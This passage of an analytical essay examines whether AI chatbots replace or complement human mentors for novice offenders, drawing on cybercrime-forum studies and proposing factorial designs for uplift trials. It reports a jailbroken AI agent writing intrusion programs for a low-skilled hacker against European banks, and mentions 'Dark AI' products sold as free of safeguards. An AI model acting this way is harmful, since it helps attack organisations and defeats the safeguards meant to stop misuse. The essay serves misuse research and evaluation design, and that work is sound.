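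A beginner in fraud needs a less dramatic kind of encouragement. If an attempt failed, a chatbot could tell him that everyone fails at first. The older swindler could tell him the same, but he would have more reason to believe her because she had failed herself and was still making a living from fraud.

### Friends, status and lessons in the Com

Encouragement is harder to separate from teaching in the Com, where the friends who help a newcomer get started may also be the people he wants to impress. The FBI estimates that thousands of people identify as current or recent members, most of them between 11 and 25 years old. Members often recruit through shared interests on gaming sites and social media. The FBI says some people join a violent part of the network first, befriend members of its hacking groups, and then develop the skills to take part in hacking. Members' status depends on their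 skills and how much money they have, and they share their screens to show off what they have stolen.

In other parts of the Com, members gain status through cruelty. Europol (2026), the European Union's police agency, reports that the more extreme the material a member produces or extorts from victims, the higher his standing. Members often livestream the abuse while others cheer. Some groups demand such material before letting anyone join. It is credible evidence that a recruit is not an undercover officer, who could not provide it, and the group can later use it against him.

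Beau-Jack Mensforth, a 20-year-old British man, was a full mentor to the people he recruited. He was sentenced to 14 and a half years in November 2026 after pleading guilty to 17 charges, including blackmail (Otto, *British man sentenced to more than 14 years in Com network sextortion*, 2026). Prosecutors said his main job was to recruit new leaders and teach them how to blackmail and exploit girls (ThreatRoundup, *Com Recruiter Who Trained Extortionists Gets 14.5 Years*, 2026). He had told police about the recruiting three years earlier, when he was about 17. Newcomers got instruction and a position in the group from him, and an audience from the other members.

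Europol says that groups in the Com also produce manuals to teach members how to commit violence, groom victims and extort them. Evidently, the groups still need recruiters. A chatbot might give better answers than a manual, but it would not give members the notoriety that draws people in. The head of Britain's National Crime Agency described "the pursuit of notoriety" as part of what made these networks new and shocking, according to the BBC's *'Sadistic' online gangs of teen boys targeting children, says crime agency*. Members need other people to watch them to gain notoriety, and members of underground forums similarly seem to want human company as well as advice.

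AI could make the Com more attractive to some teenagers and less attractive to others. If hacking skill earns status, a teenager who has already learned from a chatbot could gain more by joining. But a lonely teenager who finds enough company in a chatbot might never look for the group. The police accounts don't show which effect is larger, because they describe people who joined and contain little about those who might have joined but stayed away.

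## What have offenders done with AI so far?

Police and AI companies tend to publicise the most striking cases, such as the South Korean ring accused of stealing data from about 90 organisations. Researchers have read discussions on underground forums to find out what ordinary offenders do with AI.

### How much of the talk is about AI?

Researchers at the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde carried out the largest of these studies. They searched CrimeBB, a database of posts copied from cybercrime forums that anyone can join, for words such as "ChatGPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They found 97,895 matching threads (each a first post and its replies) that began between 1 November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and 10 December 2025.

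They read 3,203 of these closely. They picked 300 at random and another 300 to represent the different topics. An AI classifier flagged the remaining 2,603 as relevant to "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and lets AI write it. One of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions.

Press coverage made the study sound far bigger than it was. Desmarais (2026), in *Cybercriminals gave AI a go — and came away disappointed, study finds*, wrote that it "analysed over 100 million forum posts", which is roughly the size of the whole database. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* could mislead readers in the same way, because it opens with "a dataset of 100 million posts" and only later explains that the researchers searched it for discussions of AI. Even the figure of 97,895 overstates how much members talked about AI, because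 a single matching word brought in the whole thread, and search terms such as "model" and "prompt" have many other uses.

The study's classifier labelled 97.3% of the threads "other", but this does not show that offenders hardly use AI. Its remaining labels all concerned vibe coding and AI-assisted hacking, so a thread about writing scam messages with a chatbot could have been labelled "other". When the researchers checked the threads the classifier had picked out, about 80% were relevant, but the specific label was almost always wrong, so they did not treat the labels as measurements. Their random sample also included common uses of AI that were missing from the classifier's selection.

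### Help for people who could already program

Some sellers offer "Dark AI", chatbots that they advertise as free of safeguards or specially made for crime. Forum members were fascinated by these products and often asked for free access, but the CrimeBB researchers found no significant evidence of anyone describing success with them, either for learning or for building working tools. One group of developers left the market after conceding that their product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". (The researchers altered the wording of all the posts they quote, to protect the people who wrote them.)

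The researchers' remark that tools were "not particularly useful" is about Dark AI, although Desmarais quotes it as a finding about "[AI] tools". Ordinary chatbots did help some members with programming, though many of the success stories came from their lawful jobs or hobbies. Most of those who benefited could already program. They used a chatbot instead of searching for an error message or consulting a cheat sheet, then spent some of the time saved checking its output.

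Beginners had more trouble because they could not tell what had gone wrong. One forum member warned that without a basic grasp of programming "you won't know what part of the code broke". The novices in the laboratory trial had a similar problem when chatbots recommended the wrong materials. When a forum member posted an AI-assisted attempt to disguise malicious software, another replied that a security analyst would be celebrating if this was the future of malware, but did not explain how to improve it.

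Beginners also have little reason to build a script with a chatbot when they can download one. Forum members sell ready-made scripts, and give them away once they become less effective.

The claim that AI mainly helps skilled people comes largely from skilled people, who have an interest in believing it. Dupont and colleagues, who studied forum discussions from the first seven months of 2025, quote an experienced malware programmer who said AI had given beginners the false impression that they could write whatever they wanted. He then wondered whether he was just trying to protect his job. By contrast, a member of a French-language forum found AI a huge time-saver and was scared to imagine a beginner with the same tools.

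The CrimeBB researchers found forum members arguing over whether using AI was lazy or a skill in itself. One said that leaving routine code to AI had quickly weakened his own skills. This is one person's impression, but it fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers who used a chatbot learned less about an unfamiliar tool. Members also reported that safeguards on mainstream chatbots hindered them, and the researchers concluded that this made it harder for beginners to use AI for crime on a large scale.

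Even if AI does help skilled offenders most, the posts rarely reveal how those members learned, so they can't show whether AI complements human teachers.

### Where AI had caught on

Members made more progress with AI in schemes that had always depended on volume. They used it to fill websites with text to attract advertising money, write cheap e-books and run social media accounts. Others used it to talk to the targets of romance fraud, in which a swindler pretends to be in love with the victim. Most of these schemes still took a lot of work. Someone who made e-books with ChatGPT had to copy the text into a document, edit it and make it sound human, often for a few hundred dollars a week at best.

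AI also made some of these schemes less profitable. People who earned money from spam websites complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors. Romance fraudsters thought some potential victims were now talking to chatbots instead, and that the rest had become more suspicious. One member who sold sexual content was advised to stress that a real woman was answering the messages, and to charge more for it.

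A study of Dread, a large English-language forum on the dark web, shows where AI comes up in the course of a fraud. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine of its communities, written between February 2018 and January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages, from acquiring hacking tools to laundering the proceeds, and searched for 32 expressions connected with AI:

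| Stage | What members discuss | Posts and comments | Number mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and skills | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details and other data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Carrying out fraud against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
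| Extraction | Laundering the proceeds | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The hacking community accounted for 62% of all mentions of AI. The last two stages had only eight mentions between them, and none before May 2024. Their small size doesn't explain the low count, because they would have had about 30 mentions if members had mentioned AI there as often as they did when discussing methods of fraud.

Sundriyal and colleagues describe AI as concentrated in the first three stages and negligible in the last three, but their figures don't quite support that division. Members who discussed forged documents mentioned AI slightly more often than those who discussed methods, and twice as often as those who discussed stolen data. The contrast is between hacking, where members mentioned AI most often, and everything else. Members who discussed banks or laundering mentioned it least often.

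These figures count mentions of AI, so a member who complains that ChatGPT is useless counts as much as one who has committed a fraud with it. The low figures for laundering fit the earlier argument that AI is least helpful once money has to pass through real people's accounts. Posts about laundering also drew the most replies, typically four, compared with two or three for other topics. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that this may be because the right advice depends on where the money came from and which country it has to reach. A chatbot could in principle adapt its advice to such details, and the researchers expect that if AI ever becomes important in carrying out fraud, it will appear in this community first.

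The paper offers three possible explanations for the scarcity of AI in the later stages, but its data can't distinguish between them. AI may not be much use there, it may not have arrived yet, or the people using it may not discuss it on a forum like Dread.

### Learning from a chatbot, or from each other

Dupont and colleagues came closest to counting conversations about learning. They kept 163 of the 12,707 threads that an AI search tool returned and labelled the subjects members discussed. The 163 threads contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 people on 21 forums. "Learning" made up 8.0% of the labels, but the researchers left it out of their analysis, partly because other subjects came up more often and partly to limit the paper's scope.

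The reported percentages all fit a total of 250 labels, which would mean that learning came up about 20 times. Around 14 of these were tutorials on malicious AI, which are different from lessons given by AI, and six were about acquiring skills. These numbers are too small to show whether chatbots are replacing human teachers, and without the analysis we don't know what the members had learned or from whom.

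In the most interesting example of teaching, some members discussed using a chatbot to rehearse social engineering (manipulating people into handing over information or access) and to judge whether they were ready to try it on a real organisation. Dupont and colleagues classify this as criminal innovation, but it would also teach and correct a beginner, as a mentor might. However, the members were exchanging ideas, and there is no evidence that anyone who rehearsed this way got better at social engineering.

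The CrimeBB researchers read forum posts but did not survey members, and concluded that newcomers value social ties as much as knowledge. Ben Collier, one of the researchers, says in Futurism's *Honor Among Thieves* that "these are essentially social spaces" and that members "really hate" it when other people use AI on the forums. One member wrote that he could find a chatbot on many other websites and came to the forum for human interaction.

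Part of the irritation was about reputation. Some members used chatbots to write long explanations of basic ideas, apparently to look knowledgeable. So people do try to fake the written proof of skill that closed forums asked for. Readers often notice, but successful fakes would not draw complaints.

People who dislike chatbots on a forum may still learn from them. A member could ask a chatbot how to fix a program and still visit the forum to joke with friends. The chatbot would then have replaced some of the forum's teaching but not its company, and posts about wanting human contact would look much the same whether or not this had happened.

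### What changed in 2026

The CrimeBB researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. The seven months or so after the original cut-off added almost four-fifths as many threads as the previous three years. The increase may partly reflect how the database collects posts, but the researchers also found a real change in members' behaviour. From January, members adopted Claude for programming on a large scale, as lawful software developers were also doing.

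Desmarais published her article about disappointed criminals in May 2026, so it describes the earlier period. By the summer, AI-assisted programming was normal on most of the forums, though it remained controversial on those most devoted to the craft of coding. Members used it mostly for the ordinary software an illegal business needs, and less for anything specific to crime.

Even as use of the tools spread, beginners complained that they still needed a good deal of expertise to get anything useful out of them. Complaints also grew about "technical debt", the problems that build up in a program when its owner takes shortcuts or doesn't understand how it works. The researchers concluded that only people who were already skilled were using the tools effectively.

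A working program did not guarantee an income either. Members often announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Prices for software work fell, and some people who lived partly on fraud were also doing low-paid manual jobs. If many people can produce the same software, the skill of producing it is worth less, and customers and trustworthy partners are still as hard to find.

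The researchers also report heavy demand for AI "skills", which members both requested and advertised. They don't define the word. It may refer to people who are good at using AI, or to files of reusable instructions for AI agents, which Anthropic also calls skills. Trading these files would be closer to selling a manual than to hiring an expert.

Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that, since 1 January 2026, its researchers have seen more offers to hire or partner with specialists who can use AI on someone else's behalf. Recruiters who used to look for programmers and social engineers were now advertising for people skilled at writing instructions for AI. Sophos sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about criminals using AI. It gives no figures for the increase, and it did not verify many of the claims members made about their tools.

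If Sophos is right, some novice offenders responded to AI by looking for people who could teach them to use it or handle it for them. Sophos describes forum members asking each other for help with setting up AI tools and using them in crime, while self-described experts shared examples and lessons. A year earlier, one member of Dread had offered $120 an hour to anyone who could recommend suitable AI systems and help set them up.

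### Would a successful learner show up?

The CrimeBB researchers doubt that secrecy explains their results, though they accept that someone who has found a profitable use for AI has good reason to keep quiet about it. Forum members gain status by demonstrating a method that works, and sellers would want to turn it into a product. The researchers saw both happen with spam websites and romance fraud, but found no serious hacking tools with built-in AI for sale.

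That argument is reasonable, but another of their findings weakens it. Discussion of using AI to write articles peaked early and then declined steadily. The researchers suggest it declined because the method worked and members no longer needed to ask how to do it. By the same reasoning, silence about AI in hacking could mean either that it doesn't work or that its users have no more questions.

Posts can also be exaggerated, as when a seller labels an old product "AI" to attract buyers. Benoît Dupont told Help Net Security that "advertising does not mean adoption" (*AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*), though he thinks the share of criminal products advertised as using AI would be worth tracking. Dupont and colleagues also warn that some of the people they quote may be security analysts pretending to be criminals.

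The most capable offenders may not use open forums. The CrimeBB researchers acknowledge this limit, but point out that open forums are still large markets and that useful methods would probably spread to them from elsewhere. Dupont and colleagues partly fill the gap by including forums that admit people only by invitation or after checks. In nearly a third of the threads they studied, contributors showed mastery of the technology behind AI. Dupont and colleagues still concluded that criminal use of AI was at the stage of experiment and curiosity in the first half of 2025. Forum studies cannot cover what happens inside small private groups like the London phishing gang.

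As in the earlier research on forums, the most serious gap is people who learn alone, because someone who asks a chatbot instead of a forum never appears in the data. Newer users left Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, so a study of the remaining posts would have found people who still wanted to ask and answer questions. Researchers found that members of criminal forums value human company, but they would also find this if beginners had left in the same way.

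People may be leaving the forums. Members complain about falling traffic, and some blame Google's AI summaries. But they also look back to a golden age in the early to mid-2010s, well before chatbots, and many conversations have probably moved to messaging apps such as Telegram and Discord. The fall in traffic therefore can't show how many beginners have turned to AI.

Researchers could test this by comparing how often new members ask questions that a mainstream chatbot readily answers, such as how to fix an ordinary program, with how often they ask questions that it usually refuses. None of these studies did so. If beginners are using chatbots in place of people, the first kind should have declined faster since late 2022, whereas a general move to Telegram should have reduced both.

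### Forum data and the newest agents

The forum evidence is also older than the most capable agents. The threads that Dupont and colleagues studied end in July 2025, the Dread posts in January 2026 and the CrimeBB threads in July 2026. The accused leader of the South Korean ring began using the hacking tool Artex only at the end of August 2026.

Still, agents were already very capable before the forum data ended. RAND's agent solved its hacking exercises with models available in April 2026. Up to the end of 2025, the CrimeBB researchers found almost no discussion of using agents to run the day-to-day side of cybercrime, and no market for it. They found some discussion of agents in the first half of 2026, but mostly for dull administrative work. So either most forum members were slow to use agents' capabilities, or those who did use them kept quiet about it.

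Slow adoption would not be surprising, because offenders have to pay for the tools, learn to trust them and find a way to make money from the results. The researchers argue that technical skill was never the main obstacle in most cybercrime, because ready-made tools were already plentiful. They are confident that AI had caused no major disruption of hacking by mid-2026, despite a few widely reported cases. In its announcement, the University of Edinburgh told industry "don't panic yet" and warned that the more immediate danger came from companies adopting insecure AI systems.

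That conclusion is about cybercrime as a whole, and an individual beginner could still have gained a great deal. Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* describes a possible example from November 2026, based on an investigation by the security company SOCRadar. A French-speaking hacker with little technical ability used an AI agent to attack more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls over nine days. He gave it 1,801 orders in misspelled everyday French, and it wrote the programs to find weaknesses, break in and copy data.

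That is about 200 orders a day, so he was hardly leaving the agent to work by itself. Investigators found him because he had left his instructions and 10 gigabytes of stolen data on a server that anyone could open. SOCRadar, like Sophos, has a commercial interest in such stories, and we can't infer how many organisations he got into from the number he attacked. But if the account is right, he did with an agent what the beginners on the forums complained they could not do with a coding assistant. The forum researchers would have known about him only if he had posted on the forums.

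## How should uplift studies account for human teachers and accomplices?

Uplift trials have almost exclusively studied people who learn alone, a group that studies of underground forums miss. The usual trial compares AI plus the internet with the internet alone, and nobody in either group has a mentor. It therefore measures uplift for beginners working alone, but can't show whether AI replaces a mentor.

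*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 guidelines from May 2026, includes a template that makes this limit easier to see. It puts the population, task, effect size, uncertainty, comparison condition and study length in one sentence. For the cell-culture result in Active Site's laboratory trial, that sentence would be roughly: among people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of such work, access to mid-2025 chatbots changed the success rate by an estimated 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −2 to 29), compared with internet access and no human help, over eight weeks. Anyone who leaves out "no human help" when quoting the 14 points is applying the result to apprentices, whom the trial did not study.

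### Four groups instead of two

To find out what AI adds for apprentices, researchers could randomly assign human help as well as AI. That gives the same four groups as in the surgical example: neither (*N*), AI only (*A*), human help only (*H*) and both (*B*). Statisticians call this a factorial trial. Suppose the success rates were:

| | No mentor | Mentor |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 40% |
| AI | 20% | 70% |

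AI adds 10 points for beginners without a mentor and 30 points for those with one. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

*B* − *A* − *H* + *N* = 70 − 20 − 40 + 10 = +20 points

The interaction is positive, so AI complements mentors in this example. An ordinary trial would compare only the 20% with the 10%. It would correctly measure an uplift of 10 points for lone beginners but miss an effect three times as large among apprentices.

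Medical researchers have used this design to compare kinds of help. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* (Montgomery, Peters and Little, 2003) describes a trial of two aids for patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure: a video with a leaflet, and an individual analysis of the patient's decision. On a score of how conflicted patients felt about the decision, where lower was better, those with neither aid averaged 44, those with the video and leaflet 33, those with the analysis 28, and those with both 27. The two aids were therefore substitutes, since the video and leaflet lowered the score by 11 points for patients who had no other aid but by only 1 point for those who had the analysis.

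### Differences or ratios

The invented trial gives the opposite answer if researchers divide the success rates instead of subtracting them. AI doubles the success rate of beginners without a mentor, from 10% to 20%, but multiplies the rate of beginners with a mentor by only 1.75, from 40% to 70%. By this measure, AI is a substitute for a mentor. Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as this kind of ratio, so a researcher could easily reach this conclusion without noticing that subtraction gives the opposite one.

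A third measure is the ratio of odds, which Zhang and colleagues used. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, consider all three for trials of this kind. The invented results come out as follows:

| Measure of AI's effect | Without a mentor | With a mentor | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | +10 points | +30 points | Complement |
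| Ratio of success rates | 2.00 | 1.75 | Substitute |
| Ratio of odds | 2.25 | 3.50 | Complement |

These calculations are all correct. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) explains that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. Saying only that AI and mentors "interact" therefore adds little to saying that both matter. Researchers should name the scale before the trial starts, because choosing it after seeing the results can let them choose the conclusion.

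The difference in success rates is a better measure than the ratio for anyone worried about how much extra crime AI will cause. A chatbot might, for example, help 10 more people succeed out of 100 beginners without mentors, but 30 more out of 100 apprentices. VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument with figures on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.67% for asbestos alone, 0.95% for smoking alone and 4.5% for both. Although asbestos multiplied the risk by about six among non-smokers and by less than five among smokers, it added far more cases among smokers, so clearing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives.

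VanderWeele and Knol recommend looking at both scales, and researchers could report the ratio as a secondary result. The choice of scale does not matter if AI makes lone beginners perform worse and apprentices perform better, because AI is then a complement on every scale.

### How many people would it take?

The main practical objection to four groups is the number of people they need. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, sets out the reason. Suppose that *n* people are divided equally among the groups, and let *σ* be how much individual results typically vary within a group. The main effect of AI is its average effect across people with and without a mentor, so each side of the comparison contains half the participants. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is

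√(*σ*²/(*n*/2) + *σ*²/(*n*/2)) = 2*σ*/√*n*

The interaction combines four averages, each from only a quarter of the participants, so its standard error is

√(4 × *σ*²/(*n*/4)) = 4*σ*/√*n*

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people. A trial therefore needs about four times the sample to detect an interaction as large as the main effect, and 16 times the sample to detect one half as large. In an example from Montgomery and colleagues, 664 people are enough to detect a main effect, but an equally large interaction takes 2,656 and one half as large takes 10,624.

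In the invented trial, the main effect is the average of 10 and 30, or 20 points, and the interaction is also 20 points. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, researchers would need about 137 people to detect the main effect and about 549 to detect the interaction. If the interaction were 10 points and the main effect stayed at 20, they would need about 2,300 people to detect the interaction.

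The 2026 guidelines say that detecting an interaction takes about four times the sample needed for a main effect. That estimate is too low if the interaction is smaller than the main effect, and Gelman considers half the size of the main effect a reasonable default assumption. The guidelines also recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI, because early studies can set a bad precedent. The stricter threshold would raise the required sample from 549 people to about 930.

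Still, the fourfold rule makes the design look worse than it is. It compares the interaction with an effect averaged over apprentices and loners, but existing trials measure the effect on loners alone. An ordinary two-group trial would need about 390 people to detect the hypothetical 10-point uplift reliably, and detecting the 20-point interaction would take only 40% more people. Large interactions are also easier to detect. The blood-pressure trial had only 212 patients, but its statistically adjusted interaction was 12 points, larger than its main effects of 9.4 and 4.2.

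A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large, and any interaction that does reach significance will look more than three times its true size on average. A result that is not significant is only weak evidence that there is no interaction. Hong and colleagues checked whether AI's effect on cell culture depended on participants' previous experience with biology or AI, or on their scores on a reasoning test. They found no clear sign that it did, but 153 participants were too few to rule out a large difference.

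Romero-Severson and colleagues draw a different lesson from the difficulty of recruiting enough people. After their pilot at Los Alamos, they argued that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies because participants and circumstances vary too much. They prefer detailed observations of how people use AI at each stage of the work. Such observations could show a mentor stopping a beginner from following a chatbot's bad advice, but they can't establish whether AI helps people with mentors more, on average, than people without them. With three people in each of the four groups, the standard error of the interaction in the invented example would be about 48 points.

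Several laboratories could share the cost by running the same trial and combining their results. For hacking, Aguirre and colleagues recommend standard tests of uplift, which would make results easier to combine. Each team should also specify the interaction as its main question in advance. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, warn that researchers often use four groups to look for an interaction but recruit only enough people to detect main effects. They advise reporting the estimated interaction with its confidence interval, so that readers can see how uncertain the estimate is.

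### The human help

Researchers must also decide what the mentor does. At Los Alamos, an expert helped participants in both groups when they got stuck. In a four-group trial, only the *H* and *B* groups would have that expert. The researchers would have to specify how long he was available, whether he could watch the work, and whether he could use AI himself. If he could use AI, the "human only" group would be getting its advice through him.

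One teacher is not enough, because nobody could separate the value of having a teacher from that person's talent. But pupils of the same teacher tend to get similar results, so each additional pupil provides less new information. If each teacher has *k* pupils, and *ρ* measures how alike their results are (from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical), the effective number of pupils is the actual number divided by

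1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*

With ten pupils per teacher and *ρ* at 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so a group of 137 pupils counts as about 72 independent ones. Kahan and colleagues cite a shoulder-pain trial planned with a *ρ* of only 0.001 among patients of the same physiotherapist. The value is probably higher among pupils learning an unfamiliar craft from the same teacher.

A good teacher also encourages people. To separate encouragement from instruction, researchers could give another group a friendly companion who knows nothing about the task. If that group did nearly as well as the taught group, much of the early-stage uplift that RAND found might come from chatbots encouraging beginners to keep going rather than teaching them. The drawback is that this would add a fifth group to an already large trial.

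### Which beginners, and whom they may ask

A loose definition of "novice" can make a task look easier for ordinary people than it is. Half of Active Site's participants came from biological sciences, although none had more than two weeks' relevant laboratory experience. Strict screening prevents this error but quickly shrinks the pool of volunteers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that more than 7,000 people were invited to a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and more than 2,000 registered. Vetting and recruitment yielded 527 usable entries for three groups in four subject areas. Recruitment on that scale would barely provide enough people for one four-group trial of a single task.

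The guidelines recommend measuring participants' knowledge of the subject and experience with AI before assigning them to groups, then balancing the groups on both. For this question, researchers should also ask whom the participants know, because someone with no laboratory experience may have a sister who runs a laboratory and could teach him.

Researchers must also decide whether participants can post questions on forums, which Active Site prohibited. Allowing questions would avoid overstating what AI adds to the ordinary internet. However, a stranger might reply with a chatbot's answer, and would not have consented to take part in a study. A private forum would be safer, staffed by experienced people who sometimes answer late or not at all, as on a real forum, though paying them would add to the cost.

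People in the no-AI groups may also be exposed to AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological risks, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants may use chatbots after hours or share what they have learned. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet group admitted to occasional use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. If 20% of the people in each no-AI group secretly had the full benefit of AI, the hypothetical interaction would shrink from 20 points to 16, and detecting it would take about 56% more people. Supervised sessions and blocked websites reduce this problem but make the setting less natural.

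Researchers who test only individuals may also get the wrong answer about crimes that people commit together. AI might add less to a team than to someone working alone, because teammates can divide the work and catch each other's mistakes. It might also add more, if one member knows how to use its advice. Because teammates affect each other's results, researchers have to assign whole teams to each group and count each team as one result. If the invented trial used teams of three, it would need 549 teams, or 1,647 people, instead of 549 participants.

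### When to test, and what to score

Short trials favour help that works immediately. A chatbot can explain a task in minutes, while a mentor may be most useful when correcting a mistake the learner keeps making. Longer trials are fairer to the mentor, but they are expensive and people drop out. Running Active Site's 39 four-hour sessions for 549 people would take almost 86,000 participant-hours. AI models also change during a long trial. The guidelines recommend keeping to one version. This makes clear what the researchers tested, but the results apply to an older model by the time they are published.

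A later test without AI or a teacher prevents researchers from mistaking help with a task for learning. They could use the results to recalculate the interaction, which might have the opposite sign if mentored beginners had let the chatbot do the work. They would have to persuade everyone to return, and those who struggled might be less willing. The test matters most for someone who hopes to make a living from a skill. An offender planning a single crime with an AI agent may not need to remember anything.

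Testing an agent alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, would show whether the beginners or their mentors had added anything. This test is cheap because it needs no participants, but someone must write the agent's instructions, and an expert might unintentionally include useful knowledge. To avoid this, researchers could use instructions written by novices.

Scoring each step, as Active Site did, shows progress that completion rates miss. But the people who reach a late step with AI may be less able than those who reach it without AI, which makes the later steps hard to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing the work into segments that everyone can attempt, even after failing an earlier one. Staff would have to prepare a new starting point for each segment, and the trial would no longer show how early mistakes affect later work. Scoring many steps also produces false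 positives. With 22 tests at the 5% threshold, researchers should expect about one "significant" result even if AI has no effect, so they should choose one main outcome beforehand.

### Letting beginners choose

A trial that assigns mentors can't show whether beginners with AI would stop looking for them. Researchers could instead give AI to a random half of the participants and let everyone spend some of their prize money on a teacher's time. If 60% of people without AI hired a teacher and only 35% of those with AI did, AI would be a substitute in the second sense, regardless of its effect on their skill. About 120 people would be enough to detect a gap that large, because the analysis is a simple comparison of two groups.

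This trial would let researchers observe whether people hire a teacher, instead of predicting it from a study that gave them no choice. But researchers would learn little about how much the teachers helped, because people who hire a teacher may differ from those who don't. Hiring a teacher in the trial would also be much safer than approaching a criminal. Researchers could make the choice somewhat more realistic by having the teacher take a share of the prize and occasionally keep all of it, but volunteers still wouldn't risk prison. Teachers should also be free to refuse pupils, since AI made some of the Google Summer of Code mentors less willing to teach.

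### Safe tasks that resemble the real thing

Researchers should test how well a chatbot teaches criminal skills by using a harmless task that takes similar skills, rather than by teaching volunteers to commit crimes. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among their criteria for such a task. They say it must not use hazardous materials, and no likely mistake should be able to create any. This rules out harmless materials that become dangerous when combined, even if the instructions never call for combining them. They also recommend observing participants at all times and seeking formal ethical review even where the law does not require it.

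Their next criterion is that few or no people should be able to finish the task without AI, since AI can add little when nearly everyone already succeeds. But in a four-group trial, if almost nobody succeeds without a mentor and almost everybody succeeds with one, AI can hardly improve the mentored group's results, and researchers could mistake this ceiling for evidence that AI substitutes for a mentor. A pilot should therefore include people with and without a mentor.

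The teachers can be lawful experts, such as laboratory technicians or professional security testers. They would not cheat their pupils, inform on them or introduce them to buyers, so the trial would measure the value of instruction more than the value of a criminal network. A trading game with play money could test some of what a network adds, by making participants find a partner and a buyer among strangers, some of whom would cheat. If a chatbot helped people complete the technical part but not the sale, that would show a limit that existing trials could not detect.

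Some ordinary rules for good trials need changing when the skill being studied is dangerous. The guidelines suggest offering AI to the comparison group after the study, as a matter of fairness. Active Site's models had no safety classifiers, so offering them afterwards would spread the capability the trial was investigating. It would be better to offer an ordinary model with its safeguards intact. The guidelines also favour publishing the data, prompts and materials. For a sensitive task, researchers could let independent experts check them under restricted access. Active Site's advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication before authorising it.

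### Evidence that trials cannot give

Even a perfect trial leaves out the decision to use AI. Everett Rogers' theory of how innovations spread, which Dupont and colleagues apply to AI in cybercrime, has five stages. People learn that something exists, form an opinion of it (often with their peers), decide whether to adopt it, put it to use, and then keep it or give it up. A trial gives participants the AI, so it starts at the fourth stage. Researchers have to study offenders to learn whether they reach that stage and whom they consult on the way.

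AI safety researchers have made little use of criminologists. Dupont and colleagues counted no criminology articles among the 1,366 references in the *International AI Safety Report*, a major review of research on AI's risks. The review may still have covered crime, since computer scientists also study it, and Dupont and colleagues attribute part of the gap to criminologists' own lack of involvement. But the 2026 guidelines have a similar gap. They draw on software engineering, economics, medicine and psychology, none of which specialises in how offenders find and train each other.

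Interviewing offenders is the most direct way to learn how they combine chatbots with human teachers. McCarthy asked homeless teenagers in Toronto whether anyone had offered to instruct them in particular crimes. Researchers could ask offenders the same question about both people and chatbots, then ask which they tried first and what they still needed from the other. Offenders might misremember or lie, and few successful ones would volunteer.

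Researchers can check people's memories against court files. A seized phone may contain chatbot conversations and messages to accomplices from the same week, which would show whether a suspect stopped asking people for advice or took the chatbot's suggestions to them. But court files cover only people who were caught, and lessons given in person leave no messages.

Forum data cover many people who were never caught, and researchers can now also follow some of the conversations that have moved to Telegram. In November 2025, the security company that supplied Dupont and colleagues with data was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces. It also had more than 240 million messages from over 87,000 Telegram channels. Universities can't easily match that coverage, so they depend on what a company chooses to collect. Even with this data, researchers would not see people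 who ask only a chatbot.

AI companies' records could show how many beginners ask for help with a crime and how many give up, but not whether a friend is helping them in person or whether the crime takes place. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links the misuse of AI to cyberattacks, which would help show whether the crime takes place. The database would need strong privacy protection for users, because asking a suspicious question is not a crime.

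These sources could supply a number that trials need, the share of beginners who have a mentor. Call it *m*. If AI does not change that share, the average uplift across all beginners is

*m*(*B* − *H*) + (1 − *m*)(*A* − *N*)

Morselli and colleagues' figure of 39% is a rough stand-in for *m*, although it is based on prisoners and a loose definition of a mentor. Combined with the invented success rates, it would give an average uplift of 17.8 points, while the usual trial of isolated beginners would give 10.

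Now suppose the chatbot led some beginners to give up their mentors, and the share with mentors fell from 39% to 20%. Overall, 21.7% of beginners would have succeeded without AI and 30% would succeed with it, an uplift of only 8.3 percentage points. In this example, the loss of mentors would cancel more than half of the uplift AI could have produced if those beginners had kept them.
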